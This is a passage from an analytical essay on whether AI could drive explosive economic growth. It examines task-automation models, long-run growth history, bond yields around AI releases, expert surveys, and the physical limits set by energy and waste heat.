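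They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same speed but had never taken over another task after 1950. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas it actually reached 42%. Further improvements in machines would then have added little to growth, and TFP growth would have lost about 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points (87% before rounding). The calculation assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace, although they would presumably have turned to other things.

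The 87% depends heavily on uncertain inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, and the higher figure would mean that productivity would have declined without new automation. The answers from ChatGPT matter even more. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated speed, the lower limit on the machine advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the queries many times, which would show how consistent the answers are, but checking whether they are right would require comparing them with other records.

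The estimates also rely on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over first use at least as much labour as the average task still done by people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

### Two simulated futures

For the simulations, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this automation speeds up production and further research. In the model, the economy invests 20% of its output each year, the population grows by 1% a year, and people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

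In the first simulation, machines keep the 3.6-point annual advantage they have had in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.

The second simulation gives machines throughout the economy the same 9.5-point annual advantage they have had in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, so growth must pass the 30% threshold between 2040 and 2060.

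Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do every task, people keep a shrinking fraction of tasks that never quite reaches zero, or 3% of tasks stay human forever. In the first simulation, the three versions show no visible difference for 75 years. In the second, the permanently human tasks prevent the explosion, and growth eventually falls back towards the 0.5% a year at which people improve. A very small set of tasks can therefore determine whether growth explodes, and it would be hard to tell which case applied from how the economy behaved in the decades beforehand.

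The second simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%. The American economy has not followed that path, and the IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% for 2026. The result is therefore better read as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve as quickly as computers have. If that began in 2030, income in the model would become infinite around 2070.

The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than its 2.5% suggests. In the version where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth very slowly approaches 19% a year. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of increasing returns. It implies that growth would explode if machines initially took over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and their estimate is 1.7%. A tiny error in what ChatGPT reported could therefore change whether growth eventually explodes,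 while changing the next 50 years very little.

The figures have also moved between versions, as the table shows. The May figures come from a talk that Jones gave at Stanford.

| Version | Income per person in 2060 if history continues | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of January 2026 | 19% above trend | none reported |
| Draft of March 2026 | 13% above trend | 9.6% |
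| Talk of May 2026 | 15% above trend | 13.0% |

The January draft also reported that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated "essentially all" TFP growth. It put the machine advantage at 5 points or more, compared with at least 3 in the March draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, describes a newer draft with σ at 0.2 and the same 13% growth in 2040. A lower σ would by itself slow growth, so other inputs have probably changed.

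Jones's essay has since appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, whose managing editor summarised it in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In the published essay, automating all cognitive labour replaces half of the economy's inputs and raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives the same figure when the share is one half and σ is 0.2. Through all these revisions, the slow simulation has stayed slow, while the fast one has become noticeably faster.

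### Why other models give different numbers

Some near-term estimates are much lower. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points instead.

Such estimates depend on how much of the economy AI affects and how much it cuts costs there. If AI cut costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of spending, TFP would rise by about 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade. If it cut costs by 30% in tasks that make up 25% of spending, the gain would be ten times as large. Both 2024 estimates cover a single decade, so neither rules out an explosion later. They also predate two years of progress in AI, so the share of work affected may have grown.

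At the other extreme, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy that reaches a singularity in six years. Their model has weak links too, so the elasticity does not explain why Jones and Tonetti's simulation takes about 40 years. The difference comes mostly from how fast machines improve and from the starting point, since Davidson and colleagues begin with fully automated software research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research and ordinary production draw on the same tasks, so machines take over research only as quickly as they take over the rest of the economy. The model therefore excludes the possibility that an economy automates software research long before construction.

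*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, traces how more computing power and better algorithms lead to automation, and how automation changes the economy. An interactive version lets users vary the assumptions and test different policies, so it produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast. In a 2024 paper, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh set out scenarios for a transition to AI that can do everything people can. Jones and Tonetti list both among the studies in which explosive growth can follow once AI automates production and research.

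These two models and Jones and Tonetti's differ mainly in how they set the speed of automation. A modeler can assume that machines will soon be able to do the last human tasks, or derive an early date from the growth of computing, but extrapolating from 70 years of American history puts that date many decades away. If people still did 19% of tasks in 2023 and machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the 4.2% a year measured in the computer industry, it would take about 70 years. For the share to reach 1% within ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year.

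### Whether the past is a guide to machines that can do anything

Economists and AI researchers also tend to disagree about weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between their forecasts to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. Critics of this view can accept that bottlenecks exist but argue that the historical data describe machines that each did one job, while AI is becoming a machine that can learn any job.

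Bayesian Investor makes this argument in detail. Once general-purpose robots can do physical work as well as a typical person, which Bayesian Investor expects around 2030, people are no longer the scarce input in any task that matters for growth, and a low σ no longer ties output to human labour. World growth could then reach at least 30% by 2040. The post also points out that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. This criticism keeps their equations but moves full automation from a distant date to the next decade, in which case their model would also produce an explosion.

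The date is the weak part of this case. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid growth in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and claims that the trend will extend to physical work. That claim is a conjecture, because METR measures work done on a computer, while Jones and Tonetti expect the last human tasks to include calming a patient with dementia at night and rewiring a renovated building.

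Evidence on how AI improves supports part of the criticism. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks from an official US catalogue of occupations. AI mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few tasks at a time. If that continued, machines could take over many tasks within a short period, and the long tail in the historical data would be a poor guide. But the study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly handle, which excludes most of the likely weak links.

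The elasticity may also not be constant. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models the fixed cost of training an AI system, which makes automation pay first where there is a lot of the same work to do. The paper applies the model to computer vision, using American data for 2023, and projects that by 2035 automation will reach 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers. As automation spreads, the elasticity between labour and AI falls from above one to below one, so AI replaces workers easily at first but not later. This elasticity is a different quantity from σ, but its fall shows how an estimate from one stage of automation can mislead about another.

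Jones and Tonetti answer the general criticism with their second simulation, which they offer as the case in which AI breaks with the past. They treat the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to fall between them. The second simulation is not a convincing upper limit. The computer industry improved its machines faster than any other sector in their study, but it always had people to do what the machines could not, and it never had a machine that could learn all the remaining tasks at once.

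Their better argument is that finishing a mostly completed job can take a long time. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. In his account, automating most tasks brings only modest gains, and large gains come only once nearly all the weak links are gone.

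Some of those links are not human. Conversable Economist adds that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt. Even Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to slow growth after 2030. Replacing every worker would therefore remove the bottleneck that Jones and Tonetti model, but the economy would still face others that their simulations do not include.

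## Observed evidence: growth history, market prices and expert surveys

The assumptions behind the theory and the simulations have to be tested against observations, which so far conflict. Growth has sped up over thousands of years, and if that pattern continued, output would explode before 2050. But growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 150 years. Long-term interest rates are too low for investors to be confident of an explosion, and most economists expect growth of a few percent a year even if AI advances quickly.

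### Ten thousand years of acceleration

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason why growth might have accelerated through most of history. He assumed that, before modern times, extra food led to more surviving children, so population rose until output per person fell back to subsistence. He also assumed that anyone might have a useful idea that others could copy, so a larger population improved technology faster.

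A simple version starts from the production function

Y = A × P^α × N^(1−α)

where A is technology, P is population and N is a fixed amount of land. If output per person always returns to subsistence, better technology shows up entirely as more people, and population grows at 1/(1−α) times the rate at which A improves. If A improves at a rate proportional to P, population also grows at a rate proportional to P. Each doubling of the population then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

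In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted such a curve to world population. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year, which shows that a curve can fit 2,000 years of data and still predict the next 66 years badly.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied more careful statistics to gross world product (GWP). In his model, the growth rate is roughly proportional to GWP raised to a power B, and random shocks such as epidemics affect growth in every later year as well as the year they strike. He puts B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), using estimates of GWP back to 10,000 BCE. This means an economy twice as large grows about 46% faster, and each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047.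 In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043.

Recent data already fall short of this curve. Without shocks or depreciation, a curve with B at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 grows at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of 3.7% a year. If the curve started from that rate in 2019, it would become infinite around 2069.

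Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse if growth destroyed natural resources that production depends on.

The ancient figures may not be good enough to support either conclusion. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Some estimates are also circular. A widely used 1978 atlas of world population defends its figure for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fits the rising curve everyone expected. A model of accelerating growth fitted to such figures may therefore partly reflect what their compilers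 already believed.

Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological datasets, which estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates, and found weak evidence against the claim that the growth rate had always risen in proportion to the size of the economy. He concludes that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates the role of invention in early farming, and that it may no longer predict such an acceleration when one of its main parameters is estimated from newer data.

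A commenter on the essay accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, since the apparent acceleration after year 1 could disappear if that year's population estimate is off by a factor of two. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data improve, and because a model with separate eras needs more parameters to fit the same history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a similar view, calling the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to output (B = 1). Any B above zero eventually produces an explosion, so his results are stronger evidence against Kremer's version than against Roodman's.

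Even if past growth came in separate jumps, another could follow. In 2000, Robin Hanson described the history of world output as a series of exponential eras, each growing much faster than the last. He suggested that output in the next era might double within days. But he extrapolated from only two or three transitions, and his estimate offers little evidence about what would cause the next one.

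### Steady growth at the frontier

The frontier means the countries with the most advanced technology, which cannot grow by copying others. The United States has been at the frontier for most of its modern history. Its output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Over the past 150 years, growth has averaged close to 2% a year, making output per person nearly twenty times larger. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that period, but none of them permanently changed the growth rate.

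Computers are the closest precedent for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares American growth with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that information technology would accelerate it, and finds no obvious increase. In the years it examines, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

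The usual explanation for the end of the acceleration is the demographic transition, the change from large to small families as countries grow richer. In an account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman writes that new ideas used to lead mostly to more people, with little change in living standards, but over roughly the last century they have led to higher living standards and fewer children. The feedback from output to population therefore stopped. Davidson argues that standard growth models with diminishing returns to research predict that growth would stop accelerating without this feedback, which is consistent with the absence of faster growth since 1880. In the same models, AI labour would restore the feedback.

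This explanation reconciles the two historical records, but economists chose it after seeing both. Roodman points out that it leaves a puzzle, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet economic growth per person hardly changed. He finds no theory of steady growth as natural as the theory of accelerating growth, so he cannot rule out that the last two centuries were a pause in the acceleration. The steady trend is still the better measured of the two records. Anyone who expects explosive growth has to argue that AI, unlike every earlier technology, can replace workers throughout the economy.

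Some countries have grown much faster than the frontier. China's growth of 10% a year for some three decades is the record among large economies. This is a weak precedent for explosive growth, because catch-up growth closes the gap that makes it possible. If output per person in a poor country starts at a tenth of the frontier's level and grows by 8% a year while the frontier grows by 2%, the gap closes in 40 years. After that the country has to develop new technology instead of copying it, which is how Japan's rapid growth ended.

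### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates may show how much growth people now expect, which past growth cannot. Someone who expects to be much richer next year will value an extra dollar less then, so she will lend a dollar for a year instead of spending it today only if the interest rate is high. Others with the same expectation will want to borrow against their future income, which also pushes the rate up.

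Suppose the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes c is c^(−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. If consumption grows at rate g and people discount next year by a rate ρ simply because it is later, lending and spending are equally attractive when

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

where r is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. For small values this is approximately

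r = ρ + γg

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, the rate is 31%, or 61% if γ is 2.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 essay that became the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They pointed out that a risk of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who might not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Since real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

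Low interest rates rule out less than this may suggest. Suppose growth stays at 2% for 20 years, then either remains at 2% or jumps to 30% for the next ten years. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the yearly yield on a 30-year bond depends on the chance of the jump as follows.

| Chance of ten years of 30% growth, starting in 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
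| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

A bond's payment is worth little to its holder if everyone is rich by then, but the bond's price today depends mostly on the futures in which the payment still matters. A small chance of explosive growth or extinction therefore lowers the price only slightly.

Long-term real yields on American government bonds have stayed in the low single digits. In this example, investors who were confident of an explosion within 20 years would demand much higher yields, but current yields are compatible with a one-in-ten chance. Half a percentage point of extra yield would in principle point to a chance of about 15%, but government borrowing, inflation risk and demand for safe assets can easily move yields by that much, so nobody can reliably infer the probability from the yield alone.

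The link between growth and interest rates is also looser than the formula implies. Chow and colleagues found that real rates on medium-term loans are higher in countries where people expect faster growth, but several earlier studies, often of short-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. Uncertainty pushes rates down, because people who fear becoming poorer save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought mostly new products instead of more of the familiar ones, people might save now to buy the new products later.

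Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains. The formula uses average consumption, but if AI enriched a small group of owners and reduced wages, most savers would expect to become poorer. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), a household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and competition for those shares raises interest rates substantially beforehand. In a later model by Maresca, good news about AI instead lowers yields because it leaves the households that buy safe bonds worse off.

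Markets can also be wrong. An investor who expects explosive growth in 20 years can bet on higher interest rates now, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. If the growth came, her winnings would arrive when money mattered least to her, and if AI killed everyone, she could not collect them. Even well-informed investors therefore have weak incentives to correct interest rates through their trades.

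Stock prices are harder to interpret. If dividends grow at rate g forever, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times next year's dividend. If r = ρ + γg, this multiple is 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g). When γ is 1, growth cancels out and the multiple is 100 whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%. When γ is 2, raising growth from 2% to 30% lowers the multiple from 33 to about 3. High share prices for AI companies may also reflect profits taken from competitors, with little effect on total output. A 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter infers expectations of high GDP growth from technology companies' spending on AI, though with great uncertainty.

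### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things affect interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how rates change when news about AI arrives. They measured yields on US government bonds before and after the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors expected AI to bring much faster growth, encouraging news should have raised long-term yields.

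Yields fell instead. In the July 2026 version of the study, the average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It seemed to begin before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models. To check whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi compared the actual release dates with random dates from the same calendar year. The declines were statistically significant for many maturities and periods.

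Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools users' predictions. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the forecast moved later. Yields fell significantly only around good news. They did not rise around bad news, possibly because even those releases raised expectations on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist by 2040. The pattern remained when they left out any three releases or controlled for economic surprises and market volatility, although it was not always statistically significant.

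In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and unlimited abundance, since money would be worthless in either case. Bond prices alone therefore cannot show whether investors have become less afraid of AI or less hopeful about it.

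Yields could also fall while investors' growth expectations rise for other reasons. The gains might go to wealthy households that save much of their income and buy safe bonds. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run or modify, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. That difference is hard to explain by the speed of AI progress alone.

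The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, yields would have fallen by about three percentage points, but the ten-year Treasury yield was about 4% at both the start and end of the period. Either other forces pushed yields up between releases, or much of the decline reversed after the six weeks. The study is good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it does not support the idea that they expect explosive growth.

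### What experts forecast

Surveys can measure expectations about growth directly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in tournaments about world politics. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

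Respondents forecast average annual US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They first gave a forecast that took everything into account, then forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents were told that this scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or slow adoption might still delay its use.

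| Group | 2045–2049, everything considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | Low and high forecasts for 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

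*Median annual growth of American GDP. The low and high forecasts are the group medians for values that respondents gave a 10% chance of growth falling below or rising above.*

The later period is more informative, because most of 2025–2029 would pass before AI reached the abilities in the scenario. Even in the later period, the median economist expects growth only one percentage point higher than without the scenario. That is closer to Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation than to their fast one, in which growth approaches 10% by 2040. The AI experts expect faster growth, but their median high forecast is still less than a third of the threshold for explosive growth.

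A median forecast doesn't show whether a minority of respondents expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10% when they combined individual probability distributions, though some experts had forecast growth well above that. The combined distributions therefore cannot show how much probability respondents gave to growth of 30%. The scenario also falls short of full automation, because AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. A respondent who believed strongly in weak links could forecast 3.5% growth in this scenario and still accept that full automation would have much larger effects.

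Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over long-run growth comes mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how soon it will exist. An earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. Someone who combined that date with an AK model would expect explosive growth around the middle of the century, while someone who shared the economists' view of AI's effects might expect a modest rise in growth. The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, but a higher probability would raise their growth forecasts only slightly, because they expected growth of only 3.5% even in that scenario.

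The respondents may not represent their professions. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but could not adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a greater interest in AI. No one has tested the superforecasters' accuracy over 25 years.

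Many economists justified their forecasts by pointing to past growth rates, the slow adoption of earlier technologies and likely bottlenecks in infrastructure. Their forecasts are therefore partly based on the steady American growth trend, and their agreement with that trend should not count as independent confirmation. A survey could add more evidence if it asked for growth forecasts under complete automation and set no upper limit on the answers.

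## Physical calculations: energy, heat, materials and the speed of building

Many of the economists in that survey expected infrastructure to hold growth back. Physics and engineering can help test this, but how quickly an economy could double its physical production is a separate question from how large production could become before reaching a limit. An economy with room to grow a thousandfold might still build too slowly to double every 2.6 years, as 30% growth requires. Or it might reach that pace and hit its limit within a generation.

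### From better-directed workers to robots that build robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "industrial explosion" for a rapid and sustained increase in how fast industry expands. Humans would probably do the physical work at first, because AI could plan and supervise it before robots could do it, for instance by talking an inexperienced electrician through a repair.

Suppose such guidance doubles what the average manual worker produces, better management triples the output of the average firm, and people who have lost office jobs double the manual workforce. Together these changes would raise physical output twelvefold, or roughly tenfold if the gains overlap a little. None of these assumptions is absurd. In mostly manual jobs, the best workers produce almost twice as much as the average, and the best firms are two to four times as productive as typical ones.

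The tenfold figure still looks optimistic, because it assumes that four times the effective labour would get four times the output from the same machines. Workers receive about half the income in British production and construction. With that labour share and an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour, four times the labour only doubles output, and the total gain is sixfold. The gain would also happen only once, and even a tenfold rise would have to arrive within about nine years to average 30% a year.

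Further growth would need robots that could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations that supply them. This would be a physical version of an AK economy, and its growth rate would depend on how quickly machines could produce output worth as much as themselves. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If a similar industry had no shortage of workers and made only more of its own buildings and equipment, it would reproduce its own value in about two years. If AI ran the equipment twice as well as people do, this would take about one year.

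That estimate leaves out wear and consumption. In the AK formula, output per unit of capital is 0.48. If equipment loses 10% of its value each year, the economy would have to reinvest 83% of its output to grow 30% a year. If AI doubled output per machine, the requirement would fall to 42%, which is high but not unheard of.

Another estimate starts from what a robot could earn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and replaces workers paid $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, it does the work of five people and earns $250,000 a year, less about $25,000 for power and upkeep. It pays for itself in under six months. But a robot also needs tools, a building and a power supply. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States imply about $420,000 of capital per worker. If each robot needed that much too, the same earnings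 would take more than two years to repay the total cost. Earnings would also fall as more robots pushed down the price of their work.

An initial doubling time of one to a few years is therefore a reasonable guess for an economy with today's physical technology and plentiful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range from a few years down to months. The world's stock of robots took about six years to double most recently, but people still build those robots, which do only a limited set of jobs.

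Costs would fall as production grew. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, so their cost halves after about three doublings. If the cost of robots fell at the same rate and the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would grow a thousandfold in about five and a half years, instead of the ten it would take at one doubling a year.

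Mathematically, this schedule fits infinitely many doublings into six years. Ord's argument about AI research implies that this would require construction time to shrink to zero. Shorter doubling times would not be enough, since machines that take two years to quadruple their number have the same doubling time as machines that take one year to double it. Fruit flies show that fast replication is possible, since they can double their total mass in less than a week, but they start from ready-made food and don't need to build complex facilities such as chip factories.

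### Power stations, mines and chip factories

Robots could multiply only as fast as the supply of everything needed to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, ignoring permits. Its fastest example is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which took ten months. In its worked example, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves. Three quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods, so the stock grows by 75% every two years, or 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth.

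A simple model shows how much delay explosive growth could tolerate. Suppose machines produce new machines equal to their own value every year, and ignore wear and consumption. If T years pass between spending the money and using the new machine, the continuous growth rate g satisfies

g = e^(−gT)

With no delay, the stock doubles in about eight months. It doubles in two years with a three-year delay, and in four years with a ten-year delay. Growth stays above 30% a year if the delay is less than about five years.

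For a whole economy, T is an average across many kinds of project. Slow projects such as mines and chip factories delay growth little if investors start them early enough. But if investors start new mines only after copper has become scarce, robot makers will have to wait for the metal, however quickly they can build. Bond yields suggest that investors are not confident of an explosion, so few are probably preparing for one. Growth in the first few years might therefore be much slower than the model implies.

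Data centres give some idea of current building speeds, since companies are investing heavily in them. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that their power demand has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years, doubling in a little under five years, while world electricity consumption has grown by about 3% a year. These figures depend on how much computing customers wanted as well as how fast anyone could build, so they don't show the maximum possible speed. Still, even a booming industry has been expanding its power use at only half the explosive rate of 30% a year.

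Small industries can grow much faster. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) examines a scenario, based on a projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, in which the number of humanoid robots rises from 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050. The stock would have to double every 18 months on average. Ordinary factories run by people could in principle manage that, since the world already has about 1.7 billion motor vehicles. But growth in the scenario slows sharply near the end, when the robots become numerous enough to matter for the whole economy.

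Zaccone and colleagues also work out when robots could sustain their own numbers, which requires the robots in use to add new ones faster than old ones retire. If a robot lasts five years, each one has to contribute more than a fifth of a new robot every year. If each contributed half a robot a year, the stock would grow by 30% a year. Nobody has data on the size of this contribution. In the model, robots match the human population by 2050 only in a test that Zaccone and colleagues call deliberately extreme.

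### How waste heat limits energy use

If production kept doubling, the heat it released would eventually warm the planet. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work. A lorry's motor gives off heat as it runs, and the brakes turn the lorry's motion into heat when it stops. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) therefore treats the heat released as roughly equal to the energy used.

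The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. Nachtrieb and Smith put annual use at 633 exajoules, an average of 20.1 TW. Spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, this is only 0.04 watts per square metre.

Suppose the heat release rose to 1,200 TW, or about 2.4 watts per square metre. That is 60 times current energy use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would get there in

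ln 60 / ln 1.3 = 15.6 years

This calculation assumes that energy use grows as fast as output and that all the energy adds new heat. The 1,200 TW level, about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, is illustrative and not a physical threshold. Since the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, 1% more heat raises the Earth's absolute temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7°C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour could raise this warming to about 2°C, if the climate responds to waste heat as strongly as scientists expect it to respond to carbon dioxide. This would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. It would do serious damage, but people could still live and produce.

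The table extends the calculation to higher levels. The two middle rows use the warming estimates in *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018), and the last row shows roughly the heat needed to raise the average surface temperature to 100°C.

| Heat released | Multiple of current energy use | Warming from simple energy balance | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW | 60 | 0.7°C | 180 | 16 |
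| 12,000 TW | 600 | 7°C | 281 | 24 |
| 22,000 TW | 1,100 | 12°C | 308 | 27 |
| 220,000 TW | 11,000 | 85°C | 409 | 35 |

The simple energy balance understates the danger of the higher levels. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, cite detailed climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse effect, where warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. If waste heat has the same effect as sunlight, the threshold is between 12,000 and 26,000 TW. At 30% annual growth, an economy would go from tolerable warming to catastrophe in about a decade.

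Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA@LISER, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He finds that the economy would reach a lethal limit about 30 years after its invention. He assumes that output then grows by 35% a year and energy use by 0.9 times as much, until the oceans boil. (The abstract says 26 years, because one step of the calculation divides by 35% when it should divide by 31.5%.)

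His temperature limit is too high, since a runaway greenhouse effect would begin long before the average temperature reached 100°C. But his growth rate for energy is probably also too high. He treats a correlation of 0.9 between output growth and energy growth as if it meant that energy use grows 90% as fast as output, when recently it has grown only about two thirds as fast. Correcting both errors gives 28 to 31 years, almost the same as his original estimate. The result still assumes that growth jumps to 35% at once and continues even as the planet becomes unbearably hot.

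Solar panels on the ground are partly exempt from the heat limit because, as *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) points out, the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only where they absorb light that pale sand or cloud would have reflected. An economy powered by them would run short of room for panels before it overheated the Earth.

### Growing without more energy

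Output could keep growing after energy use stopped growing if each unit of energy produced more value. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, doubts that this could last. He shows that growth in energy use has to end, because at 2.3% a year it would raise energy use tenfold every century and boil the oceans in just over 400 years. He expects energy use to peak much sooner, possibly within decades.

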